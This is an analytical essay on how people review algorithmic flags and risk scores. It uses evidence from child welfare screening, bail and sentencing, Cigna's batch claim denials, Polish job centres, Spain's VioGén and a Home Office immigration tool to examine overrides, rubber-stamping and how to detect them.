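At the New Mexico trial, officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reported that the company's head of child safety policy attributed the over-reporting to federal reporting rules. This defence has some merit, because a company can be fined for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much. The company sets the threshold, and the police have to deal with the wrong flags that result. However, the law doesn't explain why details were missing from the tips, since it largely lets companies choose what to include.

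In its reply to Grassley, Meta wrote that it had made over 100 technical improvements since May 2024, including safeguards against duplicate and "low-signal" reports, and complained that NCMEC had not acknowledged them. McNulty had, however, told the jury that reports had improved over the previous two years. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta has since agreed to add the last known location and port numbers to Instagram reports. Port numbers help to identify one user among many who share an internet address. In a later letter published by the committee, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting.

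### Why one office can do both

HMRC staff acted on nearly every travel match, while staff at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) left alerts untouched for years. In both agencies, staff did what took less work. To act on a flag, HMRC staff stopped the payment and sent a letter, leaving the rest to the claimant. SSA staff had to trace the wages and recalculate the benefit, while ignoring the alert took no effort.

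If a bank makes its analysts write a page to justify closing an alert but lets them report a customer with one click, they will probably report too many customers. If it requires the page for reporting and one click for closing, they will probably close alerts that they should have reported.

Reviewers short of time may also decide by the type of flag instead of reading the case, as doctors seem to do with drug warnings. Suppose an office receives 50 flags of type A, of which 30 are right, and 50 of type B, of which 20 are right. If its staff accept every A and dismiss every B, they wrongly act against 20 people and ignore 20 correct flags. But the number of flags they accepted equals the number that were right, 50 out of 100, so a manager who looked only at the totals would see nothing wrong.

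### Raising the threshold

One way to reduce alert fatigue is to raise the threshold for flagging, so that reviewers see fewer wrong flags, but this also removes some correct ones. Whether the organisation then catches more real cases depends on how many correct flags its reviewers were ignoring before.

If the invented bank's analysts overlooked fraud about as often as Wolfe's participants overlooked equally rare tools, they would dismiss roughly 23% of the correct flags at the low threshold, 17% at the medium one and 11% at the high one. The bank would then catch about 730, 750 and 620 frauds respectively. Lowering the threshold from medium to low would give the analysts 20,000 more flags to read, and the bank would catch slightly less fraud. Raising it from medium to high would cut their reading by three-quarters, but about 120 more frauds would get through. The bank would catch more fraud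 at the high threshold than at the medium one only if its analysts were dismissing over 30% of the correct flags at the medium one. These rates come from a laboratory task, so a real bank would have to measure its own, for example by mixing known frauds into the queue.

A higher threshold also makes mistakes harder to find. An alert that an SSA employee ignores still has a date, so auditors can count how long it has waited. A case below the threshold leaves no such record. The police also never see a threat that a company decides not to pass on, which is why OpenAI faced criticism over an account linked to the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

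Making flags harder to ignore can also cause harm. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction* (2010), Strom and colleagues tested a warning that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these warnings, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

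Better information can reduce wrong flags without losing as many correct ones. The SSA's software raised alerts without accounting for household size, although parents of several children can earn much more before a child's payment changes. The 2012 auditors recommended that the agency consider including it. Doing so would have removed many of the 46 pointless alerts in their sample and kept those about wages that did affect a payment.

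## Overrides: evidence from child welfare screening

A reviewer who overrides the software may be correcting an error or introducing one, and the number of overrides doesn't show which. An override is corrective when, for example, a call screener sends an investigator to a child in danger whom the software had scored as low-risk.

Suppose that 40 of 100 flags are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 20 of these along with 12 of the 60 correct ones. With these 32 overrides, the reviewer gets eight more cases right than someone who follows every flag. A reviewer who rejected 32 flags at random would reject about 13 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, and would get about six fewer cases right than someone who follows every flag. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them reject wrong flags.

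Few organisations can do this calculation, because they don't know which of their flags were wrong. Child welfare agencies have come closer than most. In one American county, a software fault produced wrong scores that researchers could later recalculate. A second county let researchers withhold scores at random, and a third recorded its staff discussing the scores.

### What the score predicts

In Allegheny County, state staff sort each hotline report before a screener makes a decision. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse. The other reports, which mostly concern neglect, made up 85% of all reports in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). For these, the screener looks up the family in a county database of earlier child welfare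 cases, arrests and other records before running the tool. If the county investigates, the investigator has 60 days to finish.

The developers produced the score of 1 to 20 by dividing the model's predicted probabilities into 20 equal groups, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5% of predictions. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) lists the probabilities behind the scores of a similar tool in Colorado. A child's chance of removal from home within two years is less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The prediction at a score of 15 is therefore that the child will probably stay at home, and a screener who dismisses the report is not contradicting it.

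Removal is also an imperfect measure of abuse, because it happens only if somebody reports the family, an investigator finds serious danger and a court agrees. If nobody discovers that a child is being beaten, the data will show a child who stayed safely at home.

The Colorado tools use only the family's history, not the current allegation, so staff must override some scores even when the software works perfectly. A child with no history may get a score of 1 even if the caller described sexual abuse, which the agency must by law investigate. If the child has a long history, the score may be 19 even when the caller described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

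### The software fault in Allegheny County

When Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. It excluded cases in which the screener had no choice, leaving 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

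At that time the tool showed the higher of two scores, one predicting removal and the other predicting another report about the same child. A removal score of 18 or more already made investigation the default. The tool labelled such cases "mandatory", and a screener could not change the default without a supervisor.

The screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after introducing the tool, but among referrals that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

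That difference of nine percentage points is a modest correction. More than half of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated, although the allegations themselves may have justified some of those investigations.

Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered investigations of almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If a case should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to whether they ordered an investigation, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners were right. The investigators did not see the scores, yet they accepted for services more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in the 11 to 15 band, compared with 15% of the others.

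There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except in the top band. The screeners were therefore better at correcting scores that were too low than at sparing families whose scores were too high. They have a reason to err in this direction, because the death of a child whose case they dismissed often reaches the newspapers, while a needless investigation rarely does.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners' access to the original records was a key reason for the corrections. The fault changed the model's inputs but didn't affect the records screeners could look up in the database. HMRC's staff had no comparable second source when they suspended child benefit based on travel records. The Allegheny screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's file without a score. People hired later may not have that skill, and nobody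 has repeated the analysis with them.

The screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who reads that a toddler has already been in foster care twice will take the new report seriously whether the screen shows a 6 or a 16. The study shows that screeners still considered the other evidence when the score was wrong, which is enough to protect a child but is different from detecting a fault. As far as the study reports, their overrides did not bring the fault to light.

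### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny study can't show whether children were better off because screeners had a score. Grimon and Mills tested this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up children's scores only for households randomly assigned to the tool. Households stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again.

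Looking up the score was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the discussions where they could. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through the state's hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not write or control.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least as large as the current estimate would arise by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The result is slightly firmer for an index that combines six types of hospital visit, where the figure is just under 5%. Grimon and Mills chose the six types before the trial, but not the way of combining them. The evidence that the scores helped is therefore good but not conclusive.

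Surprisingly, the scores helped the teams choose better cases without making them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whose reports the teams dismissed also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards if the team had seen a score. Nobody had investigated those families, so the most likely reason is that the teams had judged them more accurately.

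Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and the timing of events slightly more often when a score was available. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The number itself may still have mattered little, and any prompt to think about the family's past might have worked as well.

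The trial also gives some direct evidence on overrides, from children who had the top score of 20 but whose reports the team dismissed. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above when it had. Teams that knew they were overriding a score of 20 seem to have done so in the right cases, though there were few such children and the difference is only marginally significant.

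### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial compared teams that had scores with teams that didn't. It had no group in which the software decided alone, because the law wouldn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group. They ranked the children in the group without scores by the score they would have had, and assumed that the software would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share as the teams did. Each child then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the team chose to investigate and whether the software would have.

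| Team's actual decision | Decision by score alone | How the estimate treats the child |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Uses the child's actual hospital record |
| Dismiss | Dismiss | Uses the child's actual hospital record |
| Investigate | Dismiss | Uses the actual record, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Dismiss | Investigate | Uses the actual record minus an assumed benefit from investigating |

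The analysis favors the software by assuming that an investigation was useless whenever the team investigated a child and the software would not have. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the children whom the software would have investigated but the team did not, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values, applying each one equally to all of these children.

Even on these terms, the teams with scores did better than the software alone unless an investigation reduced harm by more than about one standard deviation. That would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and the rest. But the difference between the teams and the software is not statistically significant, so the two may be equally good.

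The software in this comparison is also weak. It ranks children by their history and ignores the allegation, which no sensible agency would do if it meant to replace its staff. Grimon and Mills calculated the results of a hypothetical rule based on perfect knowledge of which children would later come to harm. If investigations are effective enough, that rule does better than the teams, so a much better model could in principle do so too. The trial supports keeping people alongside this particular score, but provides little evidence about a future model that can read the caller's account.

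Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Child welfare screening may be a case where the combination helps, because the teams know the allegation, which isn't part of the software's input.

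### Teams that kept their own opinion

The trial measured outcomes but did not record what the teams said. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) includes transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county videotaped the meetings soon after it introduced a similar tool. The usable recordings cover 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report.

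Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team that had meant to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uneasy about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, so the team alerted the colleagues already dealing with the family. Both changes were towards more investigation. Overall, the scores were not significantly related to the decisions.

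When the score matched the team's judgment, the workers noted this with satisfaction and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one of them called "useless". When a score differed from their judgment, they looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. Some of these reasons were good, for example that the tool had no data on the current injury or a recent divorce. But several workers explained a score by the parents' criminal records, which the Douglas County tool doesn't use. So a worker who dismisses a high score because of an old conviction is correcting for something that didn't affect it.

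This result may differ from that of the trial, in which a very similar tool seems to have prevented injuries, because people saw the score at a different point. In the trial county, the team looked it up after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. In Douglas County, the team looked at it only after discussing the case and forming a view. A score seen early can change what people discuss, but this would not show up as a changed decision because they have not yet made one. The laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest that a wrong score can also mislead people more easily when they see it early.

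The other explanation is that such tools have only a small effect and the trial's result was partly luck. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, which found that workers given scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no more likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills point out that the Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on the children themselves, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

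Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, also found small effects. They studied a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Their data contain about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report, but their main estimates use only 6,845. Teams that used the score investigated somewhat fewer low- and medium-risk reports and sent more low-risk families to a less formal assessment. The score did not lead them to investigate more high-risk reports. Its effects faded after the first months, although teams were looking at it more often by then.

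The evidence for these estimates is weak. The paper's abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool was introduced, but its list of limitations explains that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same, so the meetings differed in ways that had little to do with risk. Without adjustment, reports for which a team used the score were more likely to lead to an investigation, not less. The fading is easier to believe because it fits the Douglas County transcripts. People who learn that a score rarely gives them new information will stop thinking about it, even if they keep reading it out.

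### Racial gaps

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, it investigated reports about Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by about half, although that estimate is less certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues had seen only slight changes in the same direction, but their data covered a much shorter period.

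The racial gap in investigations narrowed most, by six percentage points, among the highest-scoring cases, where the default is usually to investigate. Racial gaps also varied less between screeners, as the few with very large gaps moved closer to their colleagues. Among these high-scoring cases, making overrides harder seems to have made decisions more equal.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, seems to point the other way. They calculated that the gap between Black and white children was 9 percentage points with workers making the decisions, and would have been 20 if the same county had followed the scores alone. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is purely theoretical,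 since nobody designed the tool to work without people.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare people who have the tool with people who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare people who have the tool with the tool alone. Together, the findings suggest that people using the tool produced a smaller gap than either people or the tool would have alone. Grimon and Mills report something similar in Colorado, where ranking by score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. They also found that the tool reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, but their sample included only 170 Black children. They have also corrected an error that made an earlier result on disparities in harm look far more certain than it was.

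A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because an agency could close it by ignoring more Black children in danger or by investigating more white families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore checked how often the county dismissed a report and then removed a child from that home within six months. This rate fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

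### Who did the research

Several of these researchers have ties to the people who built the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan leads the work at the Auckland centre that developed the Colorado tools, and earlier helped create Allegheny County's. She co-wrote both the Rittenhouse study and the one with Haim. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also co-wrote the Rittenhouse study, leads a research programme on such tools with Vaithianathan. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, but their trial is part of that programme, and the Auckland centre supplied the scores and assigned the families to groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, who co-wrote the study of the software fault, had previously written about the Allegheny tool's development with its developers. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing the tool they studied.

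The most favourable results come from researchers with such ties, and the most sceptical account of how workers use scores comes from researchers without them. That is a reason for caution, but Haim and Vaithianathan published disappointing results about a tool of the kind Vaithianathan's centre builds, and developers can't easily influence hospital records. An independent team could settle the question by repeating the Colorado trial in a county with more children.

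### Judges who override risk scores

The main evidence against overrides comes from courts. Many American judges see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, and they can disregard it. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise several studies of bail. Reformers had expected the scores to reduce the number of people in jail, but it fell by less than they had hoped or not at all, largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

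In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang evaluated judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in bail cases. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it lacked and to react less strongly to striking details.

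Overrides can also be unequal. In Alex Albright's study of Kentucky, described earlier, the racial gap widened after the state introduced the scores.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though they used the scores less over time. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and one reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. If sentencing is meant only to reduce reoffending, those overrides were mistakes. But many judges believe that young people are less to blame for what they do, and a prediction of reoffending has no bearing on blame.

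De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The Allegheny screeners did the reverse, correcting scores that were too low and often accepting ones that were too high. In both places, people caught the errors that conflicted with what they already feared or valued. An organisation probably can't rely on overrides to catch errors in both directions.

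### A score made from past surveillance

Some critics think all these comparisons rely on a flawed measure, because the outcome the score predicts is a product of past surveillance. Virginia Eubanks made the best-known version of this argument about Allegheny County in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Families who rely on public clinics, benefits and drug treatment leave records in government databases that families who pay for private help don't. Agencies then investigate the families they know about, find problems in some of them and remove some of the children. A model trained on those removals will give families with long records high risk scores, even if some of them are only better documented.

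If this is right, it also distorts the evidence on overrides. A screener might dismiss a report with a score of 18 because the family's long file contains nothing worse than requests for help. A study that treats a high score as the correct answer would record this as a failure to follow good advice. Haim and Vaithianathan found that decisions based on the score would have matched later removals better than the staff's decisions did. But the developers had trained the model to predict removals, whereas the staff were applying a legal test to a current allegation.

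The best reply is that the scores also predict outcomes that child welfare agencies don't produce. In the Colorado county, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with abuse and neglect. The score therefore reflects some real risk, but it could still exaggerate that risk for heavily documented families. Some of the hospital visits may also reflect poverty more than bad parenting. The visits counted include emergency visits for conditions like asthma that earlier treatment might have prevented, and a child may miss that treatment because a parent is neglectful or because the clinic is a long bus ride away.

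Grimon and Mills give the critics some support. When they compared the teams with the score-only rule, the rule's additional investigations of Hispanic and low-income families did not seem to reduce harm any further. Discounting a long file may sometimes be the most useful override a reviewer can make.

### When overrides help

The clearest difference between the good and the bad overrides is what the reviewer knew. The Allegheny screeners had correct records that the faulty model lacked, the Colorado teams had the caller's account, and the successful bail judges used facts that weren't in the score. But extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome, and vivid details often don't. Every judge at a bail hearing sees things that aren't in the algorithm's data, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and most of them made worse decisions because of what they added.

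Workers also benefit from knowing what the software has left out. Those in the Colorado trial had learned which facts the score already included, so they could avoid counting them twice. If a family's history has already raised the score to 17, a worker who mentally adds a few points for the same history will overestimate the danger. The Douglas County workers believed that the tool used criminal records, so they were liable to make the opposite mistake and subtract something the tool had never added.

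The Colorado teams also had an advantage over a judge sitting alone because they had to agree unanimously, so any member with doubts could stop a bad override. Grimon and Mills looked for signs that larger teams benefited more from the score, and found some for equality but no clear ones for children's safety. Nobody has randomly assigned the same cases to individuals and to groups in a child welfare office, so it remains a reasonable guess that discussion is important.

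People can be expected to get better at overrides with experience only if they find out which of their overrides were right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they investigated or dismissed. A screener could therefore make the same bad override for ten years and still believe it was right.

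## Rubber-stamping and how to detect it

If reviewers hardly ever override the software, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may approve whatever reaches them. Rubber-stamping means approving flags without an examination that could have led to a different decision. It is a feature of how the review is set up, including how much time reviewers have, what the screen shows, which answer takes less work, what the employer rewards and whether reviewers have the authority to say no. Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault of judgement, in which a reviewer has the evidence and follows the software anyway.

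To tell rubber-stamping from a lack of information, we can ask whether a more careful person in the same job would have decided differently. Without payroll records, even a more careful reviewer at HMRC would have stopped most of the same child benefit payments. More careful staff would have helped the man in Jacksonville Beach, because the officer there had evidence against the face match.

A reviewer who rubber-stamps the software's flags will be right whenever the software is, but the organisation still misleads people when it tells them that a person checked their case.

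### One agreement rate, two offices

A high agreement rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as proof. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flags and confirm 950 of them.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags confirmed | 950 of 950 | 600 of 600 |
| Wrong flags confirmed | 0 of 50 | 350 of 400 |
| All flags confirmed | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
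| Planted wrong flags confirmed | Almost none of 50 | About 44 of 50 |

The first office made no mistakes, while the second wrongly acted against 350 people. The agreement rate *A* can't distinguish the two offices because it depends on three unknown numbers: the precision *p*, the share *c* of correct flags reviewers confirm, and the share *w* of wrong flags they confirm.

$$A = p\,c + (1-p)\,w$$

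Planted test cases measure *w* directly. The organisation prepares 50 cases whose files contain good evidence against the flag, mixes them into the queue, and intercepts the decisions before they affect anybody. The second office confirms 87.5% of its wrong flags, so it should confirm about 44 of the 50. Fifty cases are enough to tell these two offices apart but too few to detect small differences. An office that confirmed none of the 50 could still be confirming up to about 6% of its wrong flags.

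Reviewers who rejected everything would also pass this test, so some of the planted flags should be correct. Those measure *c*, and the office can then calculate its precision:

$$p = \frac{A-w}{c-w}$$

For the second office this gives 0.075 / 0.125, or 60%. If reviewers confirm correct and wrong flags equally often, the formula divides by zero, because their decisions then contain no information about which flags are right.

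Testing reviewers with planted wrong flags can mislead if the planted cases are too easy. Real wrong flags tend to be borderline, and a reviewer who catches an obvious fake may still approve a borderline one. Reviewers may also recognise the fakes, for example because an invented claimant has no history in the benefit system.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Time records are an easier test, since many computer systems already keep them. A very short review time can show that nobody read the file, but a long one is weak evidence that somebody did, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. Averages can also hide rubber-stamping. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 90 flags and ten minutes on each of another ten averages about a minute per flag.

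The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PXDX system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

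That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. The 1.2-second average seems to come from dividing the time spent on a batch by the number of claims in it, so probably no doctor looked at any single claim for that long. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records when they signed. If so, automation bias can't explain the denials, because the doctors had no contrary evidence to overlook. If someone had planted 50 claims whose medical files justified the test, even the most conscientious doctor in the company would have denied all 50, because the doctor wouldn't have seen those files.

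Cigna may have worked this way to save money. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. By those figures, denying the nerve test would save money only if nobody reviewed the claims properly. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, and one doctor had denied 121,000 in two months.

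Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster. It said the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was "incorrect", but declined to give details. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reported that a House of Representatives committee opened an investigation. Two Cigna health plan members sued in California, and according to The Hospitalist, the company called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

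The timing is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine the claims, which matters because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. It does not show that the denials were wrong, because the list may have been medically sound for most patients. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said it targeted unneeded or even harmful care.

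Timing is less informative about Cigna's other reviews. Doctors deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance were supposed to take four minutes per request, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of these doctors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do the job well in that time. But four minutes is long enough to read something, so only planted cases or a second review could show how many mistakes the target caused.

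### What successful appeals can show

Appeals get a case examined again, but they can reveal errors only in the denials that people appeal. Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If half of those appeals succeeded and every appeal reached the right answer, Cigna would reverse 2.5% of its denials. The other 95% would not be re-examined, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 2.5% and 97.5%.

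The bias can go either way. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which makes the original decisions look worse than they were. People who are ill, busy or unsure of the rules may give up on a good case, which hides mistakes.

The person who reviews an appeal can also repeat the error. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified. Anyone counting only Cigna's internal appeals would have recorded the first denial as correct.

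### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, had no access to most programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that they could not appeal against the result, and that the labour ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016.

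The ministry intended the tool to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Critics usually point out that clerks changed only 0.58% of its results, or about one in 170. That rate is very low for a simple scoring system, but it doesn't mean that every clerk deferred to the computer.

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that clerks used the tool in different ways. For many, the computer made the decision. Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a particular profile could presumably get it by recording an answer differently, and the system would have counted this as agreement.

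The 0.58% therefore doesn't distinguish clerks who left the decision to the software from clerks who made it themselves before the software produced a result. An observer at the interviews could have told them apart, as could an actor who gave many clerks the same answers. If the clerks recorded those answers differently, some were exercising judgement, though not necessarily good judgement. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

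### Spain's VioGén scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software assigns a risk level. Each level carries compulsory protection measures, so an officer who accepts the level largely decides what protection the woman gets.

The usual claim is that officers accept VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes the figure to officials. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, traces it to a 2014 study, and the ministry has revised the questionnaire since then. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, but the figure is a share of cases,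 so a few officers may have made most of the changes.

Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current procedure, keeps this rule and reduces the number of levels from five to four. Suppose 5% of scores are too low and 5% are too high. An officer who noticed every error could correct only the scores that were too low, and so would agree with the software in 95% of cases.

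Officers also use their judgement earlier, when they fill in the form, as happened in Poland. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that, according to two policewomen, almost every question requires the officer to judge something, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. Officers may also complete the form several times within 72 hours, before they send the case to court, and only the last version counts. This is meant to let them add missing information, but an officer who thought a level too low could also change an answer, and nobody would record an override.

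Deaths of women with low scores don't show whether officers rubber-stamp the scores either. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims (56%) had scores of negligible or low risk. About 87% of active cases in 2021 had those scores, so women with higher scores seem to have been in greater danger, as the system predicted. To show rubber-stamping, someone would have to find out what the officers knew in those 55 cases and whether they had time to consider it.

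Leaving a low score alone is usually reasonable. Of the 211 women with the lowest score in one sample described by Martínez Garay, three reported further violence within three months. But a mistake can do serious harm. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home three weeks after police assessed her as medium risk. That rating meant a follow-up within 30 days, while high risk would have meant one within a week. Police arrested her former partner.

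Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. The interior ministry rejects Eticas' audit. It told elDiario.es, in an article copied by the AI Incident Database, that 31 interviews were insignificant beside more than five million risk assessments. The ministry's head of research on gender violence told the BBC that nobody can interpret the system without its data. Both objections are fair, but the ministry had refused Eticas' offers of a free internal audit.

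### Hiding the score

Hiding the score from reviewers in randomly chosen cases can show whether it changes their decisions. If they confirm 90% of flags when they see the score and 60% when they don't, the score strongly influences their decisions. That influence may be good, because an accurate score should change some decisions.

If reviewers make the same decisions when the score is hidden, the result is just as ambiguous. They may be judging every case carefully, or they may be approving everything whether or not they see a score. The Douglas County screening teams were not rubber-stamping, but hiding the score from them would have made little difference, because they discussed each report and mostly kept their own opinion.

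The DWP's checks on benefit advances show how to detect rubber-stamping, because employees judge flagged and randomly chosen requests without knowing which are which. If they decided without reading the requests, they would refuse both groups equally often. The department's comparison of its model with random selection suggests that they refuse flagged requests about three times as often as randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that they respond to what is in the requests, although their refusals may still be wrong.

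In Spain, officers could write down their own estimate of a woman's risk before the software shows its level, and then apply whichever is higher. This would show how often they agree with the software unprompted, unless they have used it long enough to predict its answer. It would also avoid withholding a risk assessment from women in danger, which would be unethical.

### The Home Office's accept button

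The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what to do about people it may remove from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained the tool's training manuals under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without giving reasons, but to reject one they must tick boxes and write an explanation.

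Privacy International fears that this will lead officials to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office replies that the tool follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, that it helps staff prioritise their work, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. But a form that makes one answer harder to give than the other has the same effect whether or not the tool uses machine learning.

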